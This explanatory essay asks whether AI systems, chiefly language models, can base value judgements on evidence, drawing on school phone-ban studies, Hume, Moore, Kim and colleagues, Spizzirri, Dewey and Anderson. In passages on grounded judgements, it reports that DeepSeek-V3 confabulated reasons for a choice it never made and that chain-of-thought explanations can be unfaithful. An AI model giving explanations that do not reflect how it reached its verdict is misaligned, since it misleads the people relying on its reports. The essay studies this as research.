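# Whether AI systems can ground value judgements in empirical evidence

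## What it means to tie a value judgement to evidence

A value judgement is a claim that something is good or bad, right or wrong, better or worse, or ought to be done. Examples are "this medicine is worth taking" and "that essay deserves a higher mark". People now put many such questions to AI systems, mostly to large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to produce text of their own. The models answer fluently, but a reader can seldom tell from the answer alone whether evidence played any part in it. We can start by taking apart a single judgement, "this school's phone ban is good for its pupils".

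### The phone ban, piece by piece

Part of that sentence is about the ban's effects, which researchers can measure. By 2026 nearly 5,000 American schools were using lockable magnetic pouches that keep pupils' phones out of reach until the end of the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) followed schools before and after they adopted the pouches and compared them with similar schools that did not. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the year of adoption, but this effect later faded. Pupils' self-reported well-being fell that year by about 0.2 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely results spread around their average), but by the second year after adoption the effect was positive, at about 0.16. Test scores barely changed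 on average, with high schools gaining a little and middle schools losing about half as much.

Every factual claim about the phone ban is what philosophers call defeasible, meaning that further evidence could overturn it. The pouches are recent, and Allcott and colleagues caution that they have too few years of data to fully separate the effect of time from differences between earlier and later adopters. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools in England. It found no evidence that well-being differed between schools that allowed recreational phone use and schools that did not, though a comparison of this kind cannot show what the policies caused. The judgement also requires a step from average results to this particular school, and a middle school in its first month of pouches is in a different position from a high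 school in its third year.

Measurement cannot determine which outcomes are good for pupils. Allcott and colleagues chose outcomes that match the reasons people give for phone bans, which concern learning, behaviour and mental health, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss some effects. One of them, the economist Matthew Gentzkow, suggests that pupils without phones may be playing and talking together more at lunch (Zaske, 2026, *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*). Measuring this would not settle whether it is good in itself or only if it raises a well-being score.

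What it means to tie a value judgement to evidence depends on whether the judgement is about final value, which a thing has for its own sake, or instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore made this distinction and added that ordinary ethical judgements all assert causal relations, although people commonly treat them as if they did not. For example, Allcott and colleagues defend using test scores partly because teachers' effects on scores correlate with their effects on pupils' later lives, including college attendance and earnings. Evidence can support or undermine each causal step in such an argument. But somebody eventually has to name a thing worth having for its own sake, such as a happy childhood, and it is much less obvious how evidence could bear on that judgement.

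The next step is to weigh the outcomes. A better third year does not automatically make up for a worse first year, and the two may not even affect the same children, since a pupil who leaves after the first year experiences the decline without the recovery.

People who agree on a figure can still disagree about its value. In *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026) studied about 3.3 million American pupils and found that phone pouches added about 0.01 standard deviations a year to growth in maths and reading. They equated this with one to two weeks of extra teaching and judged the pouches cost-effective. In *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, Barshay (2026) cited the more exact figure from the same research, 0.0087, and considered it tiny, because she had been taught in graduate school that even a tenth of a standard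 deviation was quite small. Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard researchers, told her that a pouch costs about $25, while tutoring costs thousands of dollars per pupil. They all accept the number but judge it by different standards, and whether the pouches are worth buying is a different question from whether they are good for pupils. Whether the gain will recur each year and add up, as Burland and colleagues expect, is still a factual question. If it does not, their case is weaker.

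Set out as an argument, a favourable judgement might look like this:

1. At this school, the ban has raised pupils' well-being without a comparable loss elsewhere.
2. Whatever raises pupils' well-being without a comparable loss elsewhere is good for them.
3. So the ban is good for its pupils.

Line 1 is mostly factual, though the word "comparable" implies some weighting. Line 2 is a bridge premise, which links facts to a value conclusion. People usually leave it out in conversation, which makes it easy to mistake a disagreement about line 2 for a disagreement about the data.

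### Hume's observation and Moore's question

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals would move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without announcing the change. He held that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who introduces it should explain how it can follow from statements of such a different kind. Philosophers now usually take the point to be that purely factual premises do not entail a value conclusion, though scholars disagree about whether Hume himself meant anything so strong. In the case of the pouches, survey results alone do not entail line 3, however many there are. Some philosophers have built much larger arguments on this gap.

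Moore's point concerns meaning. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his book, he observed that whatever definition of "good" someone offers, it still makes sense to ask whether the thing that fits it is good. If "good" means "what we desire to desire", we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire some particular thing. This seems to be a real question, which it would not be if the two phrases meant the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* gives the familiar short form, "it is pleasant, but is it good?", and notes that the same question arises for "right" and "ought". In the school example, we can accept that the ban raises well-being scores and still ask whether it is good for the pupils. Moore concluded that "good" names something simple that no definition can capture, but philosophers still dispute whether his open-question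 argument shows this.

### How a language model comes to a verdict

A model that has just received the phone-ban question produces its answer from three sources, which its developers and users supplied at different times.

The oldest is text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which teaches it both facts and ways of evaluating them. Evidence can enter because the collection may contain studies, such as those on pouches. It will also contain headlines about those studies and opinions from people who never read them. Training rewards the model for matching the text closely, regardless of what the text was based on. A model whose collection ends in the summer of 2026 also won't know about a result published that November unless someone supplies it later.

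Developers then train the model on feedback. In the common method, as Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes it, people look at two answers and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

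$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards one as A's lead grows. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly. This training reflects evidence to the extent that the raters have checked the answers against it. If a rater prefers the more confident of two paragraphs on phone bans without knowing the research, that choice trains the model to write confident paragraphs.

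Last comes the prompt, the text that a user or a company gives the model along with the question. It can include documents about the school, or permission to search for them, and this is the most direct way for evidence about one particular case to reach a verdict. It can also include a rubric, a written list of criteria for the model to apply. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied model judges, which are language models that people use to grade or compare pieces of work, here summaries of documents. In one of their set-ups the judge scores each summary on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and a weighted sum gives the ranking:

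$$\text{total} = \sum_{c} w_c \times \text{score}_c$$

Evidence belongs in the scores, whereas the criteria and their weights *w* are value choices made by whoever wrote the rubric. Tapwal and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure in which the judge must write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, before scoring anything, and can't edit the notes afterwards. The aim is to record the evidence before the judge has a preference to defend.

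### What makes a judgement grounded

A grounded judgement rests on relevant evidence and would change if that evidence changed. We can test for this by checking whether the judgement changes when the relevant facts do, as it should, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

A model might call a phone ban good for pupils after reading a file on a high school in its third year of using phone pouches, where well-being is up and suspensions are back to normal. If it gives the same answer with equal confidence when the file instead shows three years of falling well-being and suspensions that are still high, its judgement did not depend on those facts. The judgement also should not change when the facts stay the same and only the presentation differs, for example when "phone ban" becomes "phone-free policy" or the two possible answers are listed in the opposite order. *The Fragility Of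 Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this second kind of sensitivity, using changes that add no moral evidence, such as moving the instructions.

Tapwal and colleagues give the wording test a precise form, which they call cue invariance. Let *X* be the evidence and *C* the cues that carry no evidence, such as a label showing who wrote a summary. The judge passes if

$$\Pr(\text{verdict} \mid X, C) = \Pr(\text{verdict} \mid X)$$

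so that knowing the cues tells an observer nothing further about what the verdict will be. They ask the same stability of the judge's explanation.

Neither test is enough alone. A model that approves of every phone ban, whatever the evidence, passes the wording test perfectly. A model that answers at random will often change its verdict when the facts change, so it also matters that the verdict changes in the direction the bridge premise implies. A small change in the facts may rightly leave a clear verdict unchanged.

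The line between fact and wording is also less clear than the formula suggests. Allcott and colleagues report that students tend to oppose the pouches. This is evidence for someone who thinks pupils' wishes are part of their good, but for someone who counts only test scores it is a cue that the verdict should ignore. So anyone running the tests has to state a bridge premise first, and a judge can pass both tests with a terrible one. For example, a model that treated children's misery as good for them and tracked it accurately would be grounded in this sense, but its judgements would be badly wrong.

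The tests do rule out justifications that sound informed but that a writer could produce for either verdict without reading a study. For example, a writer could easily say that a phone ban removes a distraction and gives pupils back their lunch hour, and about as easily say that it starts fights over enforcement and moves the distraction to laptops.

Wu recorded a similar case with DeepSeek-V3. Comparing two responses, the model chose B and criticised A as unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then falsely told the model that it had preferred A and asked why. The model praised A as focused and clear and found fault with B. It detected the false attribution in 99 of 100 trials, but a reader who saw only this second explanation would have had no sign that anything was wrong. People did far worse in a related experiment, in which Wu secretly swapped some of the choices that 50 participants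 had made between AI responses. The participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps, and some justified the response they had not chosen by citing details found only in it.

A similar pattern appears in plain factual comparisons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave contradictory answers to pairs of logically opposite questions, with reasoning that could look coherent each time. The contradiction is visible only when someone compares the two answers, so the tests for a grounded judgement compare verdicts across altered cases, and a close reading of one explanation is a poor substitute.

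### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI and values often treat three questions as one. One is whether facts can support value judgements at all, a philosophical question whose answer doesn't depend on AI. Hume's is-ought gap and Moore's open-question argument bear on it, as do replies such as Elizabeth Anderson's, which sets conditions under which experience counts as evidence about value.

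Experiments can test whether a given system responds to the relevant facts. Even someone who doubts that facts ever support values can run such a test, by assuming a bridge premise and checking whether the model's verdicts follow the facts that the premise makes relevant. A philosophical proof that facts do support values would not show how a particular model behaves. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a related distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. Good performance can include recognising much of what matters. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models asked to write rubrics for moral cases covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written rubrics. This is evidence that models can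 identify relevant facts and see why they matter, but it doesn't show whether a verdict would change if one of those facts were different.

One round of testing cannot show whether a system will keep responding to the facts. Developers replace models and companies rewrite rubrics, so a judge that passed both tests in spring may fail them by autumn. A grounded judge should still change its view when new evidence warrants it. For example, a model might withdraw its support for phone pouches in November 2026 because it had read Burland and colleagues. But if its view changed after a software update, with the same studies in front of it, the cause was something other than evidence.

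## The view that data never yield values without a principle

The argument for the school phone ban needed a bridge premise about pupils' well-being. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argued that an AI system cannot learn such a premise from data alone, for example by being trained to agree with what parents, teachers and pupils approve of. In their view, what people value is a fact about those people, and a machine cannot infer what is right from it without an ethical principle. They developed this argument in two later papers.

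Part of the trouble is that "values" is ambiguous in research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that the word can mean whatever people find desirable, which researchers can discover by watching and asking them, or ethical principles, which observation alone cannot establish. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited alignment papers and found that most still do not define values and use "preferences" instead.

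Kim and his co-authors call alignment mimetic when a system imitates human activity that bears on values, such as choices, survey answers or moral talk, and anchored when the system's behaviour is tied to final values such as honesty or health. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as misleading an armed madman who is looking for your spouse.

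### From what people do to what they ought to do

Their main example has two lines:

1. Few people tell the truth.
2. Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical.

Kim and colleagues argue that the inference is invalid, even if its conclusion is true. The conclusion of a valid deductive argument cannot contain information that the premises lack, and line 1 contains nothing about right or wrong. They call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, borrowing Moore's term.

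Designers or users commit a fallacy when they treat the output of a program that copies people as guidance on what is right. The program itself commits none, because it does not argue for anything. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon produced similar ones. A robotic wheelchair also learned by imitation, keeping to the right after watching pedestrians do so. Kim and colleagues think it could have turned into a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair turned out well because its designers had picked considerate people for it to imitate, and that choice already relied on an ethical judgement.

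They take the general rule behind the example from the philosopher Daniel Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015), which states, "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." Normative statements include all value judgements. Singer includes the word "relevantly" because of a technical problem.

### The "or" objection

The rule is false without that word, as the logician A. N. Prior showed in 1960. His example starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England and concludes that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference is valid because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true, and the conclusion contains an "ought".

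In *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), Woods and Maguire set out the dilemma that facts entail an "ought" however we classify the "or" statement. If we reclassify it as purely factual, we can combine it with a second factual statement, that tea-drinking is not common in England, and the two entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The same trick works on the deception example. From "few people tell the truth" it follows that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. Kim and colleagues accept that this is valid, but they call its ethical half groundless, since nothing in the premise supports it. We could replace that half with "deception is wicked" and the argument would be just as valid. They therefore add a grounding condition. Let *N<sub>c</sub>* mean that the conclusion is normative, *G<sub>c</sub>* that the premises alone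 ground it, and *N<sub>p</sub>* that at least one premise is normative:

$$(N_c \wedge G_c) \rightarrow N_p$$

If no premise is normative, then either the conclusion isn't normative or its normative part has no support.

Singer's proof explains why such a conclusion cannot guide anyone. He represents each of a person's open possibilities as a pair: a way the world might be and a complete set of norms for acting in it. Factual statements can rule out worlds but not norms. Suppose Rachel has not decided whether she ought to give to charity. Her open possibilities include one pair whose norms require her to give and another whose norms allow her not to. If she accepts the factual premises of a valid argument, both pairs are compatible with them. The conclusion of a valid argument holds wherever its premises hold, so both pairs are also compatible with the conclusion, and Rachel is as undecided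 as before. Prior's conclusion restricts the norms only in worlds where the English rarely drink tea, and anyone who accepts his premise has already ruled out those worlds.

Singer's proof is sound, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Woods and Maguire show that a parallel result holds if we pair each world with an octopus instead of a set of norms. The proof depends on first sorting statements into factual and normative, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. John Searle argued that saying "I promise to give you five dollars", in the right circumstances, creates an obligation because of what promising is. If he was right, a report of what somebody said can entail an "ought". Singer's scheme then works only if that report counts as normative, which Woods and Maguire find implausible. Still, Searle's case is little help to someone defending imitation, because the meaning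 of "most people lie" doesn't include the claim that lying is right. Singer also confines his proof to deductive arguments, so one can reply that evidence can support a value judgement without entailing it.

### Adding the missing premise

The obvious repair is to supply the principle:

1. People value a certain thing.
2. Machines ought to have our values.
3. So machines ought to value that thing.

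Line 2 is normative, so the argument is now valid. Kim and his co-authors agree, but they reject the argument because they think line 2 is false. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. They also argue that line 2 defeats itself, since people don't want all the values they observe in one another. A machine that took on our observed values would take on some that we reject.

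A defender could insist that machines ought to have our values no matter what. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) reply in *Taking Principles Seriously* that this only raises the same problem at another level, because we can then ask what facts would justify imitating our values so perfectly.

A more sensible defender would keep bad behaviour out of the training data. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable, but argue that the machine's norms then come from its trainers' principles, which the trainers should state and defend. They illustrate this with the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Leaving race out of its scenarios was itself an ethical choice. The results therefore don't describe people's actual prejudices, and people's other preferences are still recorded without ethical scrutiny.

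Another research team pooled the website's answers by a voting rule. Adding the premise that the winning option is the right one makes the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues doubt that premise, citing the Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. They have similar doubts about training a system on the intuitions of professional ethicists. To check that ethicists are usually right, we would need to know the right answers independently, and then we could have started from those answers.

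These objections work well against the crude premise, but a developer could propose a better one, for example that machines ought to follow the values people would keep after informed reflection. Cheating and slavery are much less obvious counterexamples to this premise. However, no survey established it either, so a developer who adopts it has conceded that data don't yield values without a principle. The remaining dispute is about which principle to adopt and how much the data can then settle.

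### How the hybrid proposal works

Kim and his co-authors want to take principles from ethical theory and facts from observation. They write the principles in quantified modal logic, which combines statements about "all" or "some" with statements about what is possible or necessary.

The procedure starts with an action plan, which states what an agent will do and for what reasons. Let *a* be an ambulance driver, or the designer of the software in a driverless ambulance. *C(a)* is the reason, that *a*'s ambulance can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights. *A(a)* is the action, that *a* will have the ambulance use them. The plan is

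$$C(a) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

where the arrow means that *a* takes the reason to justify the action. Nothing in the plan limits it to emergencies.

Next comes a principle. The generalization principle requires that *a* can rationally believe the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted on them. Applied to the plan, it gives what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition:

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

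In the innermost part of the formula, everyone adopts the plan, the siren still gets *a* there sooner, and *a* uses it. *P* means that it is physically possible for all three to hold at once, and the diamond means that *a* can rationally believe this.

The last step is to find out whether the test proposition is true. The whole argument then runs:

1. The plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true.
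2. If all ambulances used their sirens on every trip, most drivers would ignore them.
3. So the test proposition is false.
4. So the plan is unethical.

Line 2 is the one that evidence can change. If trials showed that drivers kept giving way however often they heard a siren, line 2 would be false, and lines 3 and 4 would lose their support. The plan would pass this test, though it would still have to satisfy the other principles. Line 1 comes from ethical theory, so neither a trial nor a poll showing that people approve of constant sirens could overturn it. The poll would matter here only if it helped to predict how drivers would behave.

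Their other two principles concern utility and autonomy. Under the utility principle, an agent must choose, from the plans that pass the other tests, one that it can rationally believe will produce at least as much total benefit as any alternative. Under the autonomy principle, an agent may not adopt a plan that it must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person consents. Observed values can matter to both principles, but only as facts. In some countries, drivers expect others to push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap; elsewhere, this is dangerous because nobody expects it. A driverless car needs to know the local custom to predict whether pushing in will cause a crash, but it does not have to agree with the custom.

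A system that applied this procedure correctly would give grounded judgements, at least relative to its principles. But the test proposition, taken literally, is too easy to satisfy, because it is physically possible, however unlikely, that drivers would go on yielding to constant sirens. Kim and his co-authors rely on this leniency in another case, in which a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian while a second car follows close behind. They count braking as compatible with the second driver's safety because a collision might not happen. The formula seems to need a threshold of likelihood to rule out the siren plan, and someone would have to choose it.

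The result also depends on which reasons the plan includes. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that lying for convenience fails the generalization test, but lying to hide a refugee passes. If everyone lied to protect refugees, the authorities would stop believing them but still wouldn't learn where the refugees were. To apply the test to a machine, we need to know its actual reasons. Kim and colleagues accept that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must follow explicit rules, and they suggest that engineers might extract approximate rules from a system that learned from data. Large language models don't come with such rules, and DeepSeek-V3 fluently defended a choice it had never made, which suggests we shouldn't rely on the reasons these models offer.

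### The Specification Trap

Austin Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025) applies the is-ought argument to the main methods of aligning current AI systems. Spizzirri begins with a person who prefers one answer to another. The choice might reflect a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding of the options, and the record looks the same in each case. More such records would not remove the ambiguity, he argues, because they show only what people chose, not what they ought to have chosen. A reward model trained on these choices therefore predicts preferences, and where raters disagree, averaging tends to suppress the minority's values.

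Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals by finding those that would make their behaviour close to optimal. Spizzirri objects that this turns a description of people into a specification for machines. In assistance games, the machine treats a person's goals as unknown, learns about them through interaction and accepts correction. He considers this a real improvement, but the machine's uncertainty is still only about which utility function, or numerical scoring of outcomes, the person has. The approach leaves out the possibility that human values don't fit a utility function at all. In his view, assuming that they do is a normative commitment that looks like a technical choice.

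With Constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train a model to criticise and revise its answers using them. Spizzirri argues that the gap between data and values reappears in training, where the model learns which revisions count as compliant but may never grasp the principle behind them. A constitution that calls for both helpfulness and harmlessness also leaves open what to do when they conflict. Training settles that balance inside the network, where the designers cannot easily inspect it.

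His argument is weaker here than for the other methods. A written constitution already contains normative premises, so nobody has to derive them from data. It is important whether a model has understood a principle or only learned to match examples of compliance, but that is a question about learning, which experiments can help to answer. A constitution based on honesty would even seem to meet Kim and his co-authors' definition of "anchored".

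The trap combines the is-ought gap with two other problems. One is value pluralism, Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. The other is what Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, in which using a system changes what value words mean. For example, "transparency" might mean giving clear explanations, but that definition is no longer adequate once systems can produce clear explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. The usual remedies conflict with each other. A developer can respect pluralism by keeping several objectives separate, but the system must eventually weigh them in order to act, and data about choices cannot determine the weights.

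Spizzirri directs this argument at closed specifications, which no longer change in response to the process they govern. He grants that they often suit narrow, supervised tools, but he wants autonomous systems to have values that develop through continuing interaction with people, including changes to the concepts themselves. He admits that this does not solve the is-ought gap and that critics could fairly call "open specification" a placeholder for a solution. People's continuing responses are also data, so by his own argument something else must determine which of them the system should heed.

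### Where the principles get their warrant

If facts about people cannot justify a principle, something else must. Kim and his co-authors follow Immanuel Kant in basing theirs on the logic of action. Hooker gives the fullest version of the argument. A hiccup is mere behaviour, but holding your breath to stop it is an action, because your reasons for doing it are coherent enough to explain it. Reasons are also universal, so if they justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. If I lie merely because deceiving someone is convenient, I am therefore endorsing the same policy for everyone. But if everyone followed it, nobody would believe such lies, and mine would fail. Because my reasons undermine themselves, Hooker concludes that my lie has no coherent rationale and doesn't fully count as an action.

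On this account, no survey is needed to establish the principles, and Hooker hopes for an "ethics engineering" whose standards rest on ethical theory instead of empirical science. Kim and colleagues are more modest in the joint 2021 paper, where they say they aim only to show how well this tradition's principles combine with observation, not to prove the tradition superior.

Their own question also applies to their argument. Someone could admit that a plan is incoherent and still ask why that makes it wrong. If the answer is a fact about what actions are, the argument appears to move from "is" to "ought" after all. The more charitable reading is that the argument starts from a norm, that we ought to have coherent reasons. This fits their claim that every value conclusion needs a normative premise, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that norm. Spizzirri raises a related objection to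 philosophers who derive morality from rational procedures. These philosophers disagree about what the right procedure implies, and behavioural data cannot decide between them.

The universality of reason may also not be enough to settle particular cases. When they introduce the utility principle, Kim and his co-authors acknowledge that one could instead give priority to whoever is worst off, or combine the two approaches. They use total benefit partly to keep the exposition simple. This choice could decide the verdict on the phone ban. If the ban raised overall well-being but left the unhappiest pupils worse off, a school that went by total benefit could approve of it, while a school that put those pupils first could reject it from the same data.

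## The view that experience can test value judgements

Kim and his co-authors would have a school turn to ethical theory to decide whether total well-being matters more than the well-being of its unhappiest pupils. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) would have had the school treat either principle as a hypothesis, act on it and see how people fared. He thought that value judgements are tools for deciding what to do when habit no longer works, and that we find out how good they are by acting on them.

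### Dewey's test

Dewey starts from the difference between liking a thing, which he called prizing, and judging whether it is worth liking, which he called appraising. Welchman (2010) explains in *Dewey's moral philosophy* that Dewey rejected the idea that our feelings simply give us our values, because it confuses what causes us to act with a reason for acting. In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey illustrates the difference with the words "satisfying" and "satisfactory". If I say that a meal satisfied me, I report a fact, but if I call it satisfactory, I judge that it "will do", which is partly a prediction about how it will serve in future.

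The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates how experience can test a value judgement with the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who loves ice cream. Once she discovers why her stomach aches, she can give up ice cream, take pills with it or switch to a lactose-free kind. She imagines how each would go and decides that lactose-free is best, because the pills are a bother and she expects the lactose-free kind to taste just as good. The encyclopedia's rough formula for such value judgements is "try it, you'll like it". She can test hers by eating the lactose-free ice cream, and if it tastes chalky, she was wrong.

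The usual objection is that this tests only means, not ends. The ice cream case takes for granted that stomach aches are bad and that good flavour is worth having. Dewey replied that we can't know how good an end is until we know what reaching it involves and what it leads to. Suppose a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Once she understands what reaching the lake would involve, she no longer wants to go. The weights we give to different goods can change in the same way. A man who normally puts price and durability above style may have to reconsider that ranking when he needs a suit for job interviews.

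This reply shows that any particular end can be questioned, but the walker gives up the lake only because she would rather not be injured or eaten. Dewey accepted that deliberation always stops somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear", but he added that we can appraise those attachments later too. So something always serves as a bridge premise, and he disagrees with Kim and colleagues about whether experience can later test the premise we rely on today.

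It also matters who has to find the results satisfactory, since a cruel person might try cruelty and like it. Dewey's test was much more demanding than that. He wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, including an action's effect on the character of the person who performs it, and on that basis he could condemn even a harmless-looking laugh at someone's misfortune. But if someone doesn't already think that the consequences for everyone count, it's hard to see what trial could show them that they do.

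### Evidence without entailment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, states the argument more precisely. She is willing to grant that no set of facts entails a substantive value judgement. But she points out that no set of observations entails a scientific theory either, because theories always go beyond the evidence for them, and nobody concludes that observations are irrelevant to science. Singer's proof covers only deductive arguments, so it leaves open the question that matters, which is whether facts can be evidence for value judgements.

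Her opponents believe that science should be free of moral and political values, and she points out that two of their arguments conflict. They say that facts have no bearing on what is ultimately good, but they also warn that feminist researchers will be tempted to deny facts that are inconvenient for their politics, such as evidence, if there were any, that women are innately worse at leading. A fact can be inconvenient for a value judgement only if it would count against that judgement. An opponent could fairly answer that the inconvenient facts bear on the judgement only through a further premise, for example that leaders ought to be good at leading. But that answer also means that facts can count against value judgements as people actually hold them.

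Anderson's main candidate for this evidence is emotional experience. Emotions such as boredom with a hobby or awe at a giant redwood are about something, present it in a good or bad light, and reflect the point of view of someone who cares. She holds that a mental state must meet three conditions to count as evidence, and she shows how emotions meet them with the example of Diane, who goes into politics expecting to love it and finds it intolerable.

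The state must have content, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way. Diane is dejected about the backbiting, what she has to do to raise campaign money, and victories in the legislature that feel hollow. She could not learn anything about politics from a gloom that wasn't about anything.

Experience must also be independent of the value judgement it is evidence for. If Diane's feelings were simply determined by her ambitions, she would have enjoyed holding office, because she was eager for it and thought the career worthwhile. Instead she was miserable, which was an unwelcome surprise to her.

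Finally, the state must be defeasible. Diane's victory felt hollow to her, but her ally Sharon tells her that it has changed the terms of the debate. If Sharon is right, Diane's disappointment came from too narrow a view and she should discount it. Further experience could show which of them is right. Sharon's attempt to persuade Diane would make no sense if feelings couldn't be right or wrong about a situation.

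Anderson thinks that once a feeling has passed such checks, we would be crazy to ignore it, except in special cases such as depression or the effects of drugs. Ignoring it would mean telling Diane to keep her original judgement whatever happened to her.

The three conditions are less secure than the story suggests. Clough (2006), in *Getting to the Point*, finds them reasonable but notes that no argument shows that they are necessary or sufficient. Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, raises a more damaging problem on behalf of opponents he mostly disagrees with. Over the centuries, millions of men have held sexist beliefs and many white people have held racist ones. They presumably had rich emotional lives, yet their feelings mostly didn't lead them to notice the wrong they were doing. The feelings of the people they oppressed don't easily correct for this, because people often adjust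 to oppression.

Mills points out that such an opponent can grant that emotions meet all three conditions and still doubt that they are reliable enough to guide us. Diane's case favours the view because her feelings went against her values. A slaveholder's contentment at dinner, by contrast, agrees with his values, and he would probably have felt it whether or not slavery was wrong.

### Diane's case in numbers

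Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this last point precise. Let *W* mean that a political career is worthwhile for Diane and *M* that it makes her lastingly miserable. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent confident of *W*. She thinks the chance of lasting misery is 0.1 if the career is worthwhile and 0.6 if it isn't. Then misery sets in:

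$$P(W \mid M) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.08}{0.20} = 0.4$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 people in Diane's position, the career is worthwhile for 80, and 8 of those are miserable. It is not worthwhile for the other 20, and 12 of those are miserable. Of the 20 miserable people, 8 (40 per cent) are in worthwhile careers. Diane's confidence that her career is worthwhile has halved, from 80 to 40 per cent, but she still can't be sure she has made a mistake.

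Sharon's argument changes one number in the same calculation. If early disappointment is common even in worthwhile political careers, because the results take years to appear, then 0.1 was too low. With 0.4 instead, Diane's confidence falls only to about 0.73.

The likelihoods, 0.1 and 0.6, express the bridge premise that a worthwhile career is much less likely to make a person miserable. A survey could measure how many politicians are miserable, but not how many of the miserable ones have worthwhile careers, unless somebody had already decided what makes a career worthwhile.

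Suppose a colleague of Diane's believes that public service is worth doing regardless of how it affects the people who do it. She puts the chance of misery at 0.6 whether or not public service is worth doing. The formula then gives 0.48 divided by 0.60, which is 0.8, the same as her starting probability, so forty years of misery wouldn't change her mind. She might still respond to other evidence, such as proof that her laws did no good. But if someone's two likelihoods were equal for every possible observation, no evidence could change their value judgement.

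The calculation also assumes that Diane's 80 per cent confidence is in something that can be true or false. Mills points out that some philosophers think value judgements cannot be either, because they are disguised expressions of feeling. Those philosophers would not assign the first number in the calculation.

Kim and his co-authors could accept this arithmetic and reply, correctly, that Diane reached a value conclusion because she put a value premise into the likelihoods. Anderson could respond that scientists also rely on background assumptions. Her own example is archaeologists who use carbon dating to choose between theories about the origins of farming. But archaeologists can check carbon dating against wood whose age they know from its tree rings, while nobody knows the worth of any career independently of value judgements. Diane can test her likelihoods only against other judgements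 of the same kind, such as what she thinks of her friends' careers. This is a real test, because her judgements might conflict, but it is weaker than the one archaeologists have.

### Research that starts from values

If evidence can test value judgements, a researcher can bring values to a study without spoiling it. Anderson proposes that value judgements spoil a study when they "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Her test case is *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues, who worked from openly feminist values.

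Researchers who regard lifelong marriage as the ideal tend to ask whether divorce does harm, and they compare families that have divorced with families that haven't. Stewart's team thought this was like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them, because marriages that end in divorce were already in trouble. Their values also led them to object that a search for harms is unlikely to turn up benefits, and that a comparison of averages treats one way of life as best for everybody. They asked instead how people differ in what divorce means to them, how they cope, and how this changes over time.

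These values shaped the design in several ways:

- The team treated divorce as a possible opportunity for growth as well as a loss, so they looked for both.
- They followed families over time, which allowed them to see whether the divorce became less important.
- They found families through court records. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who concluded that divorce scars children for life, had drawn on people she met in a clinical setting.
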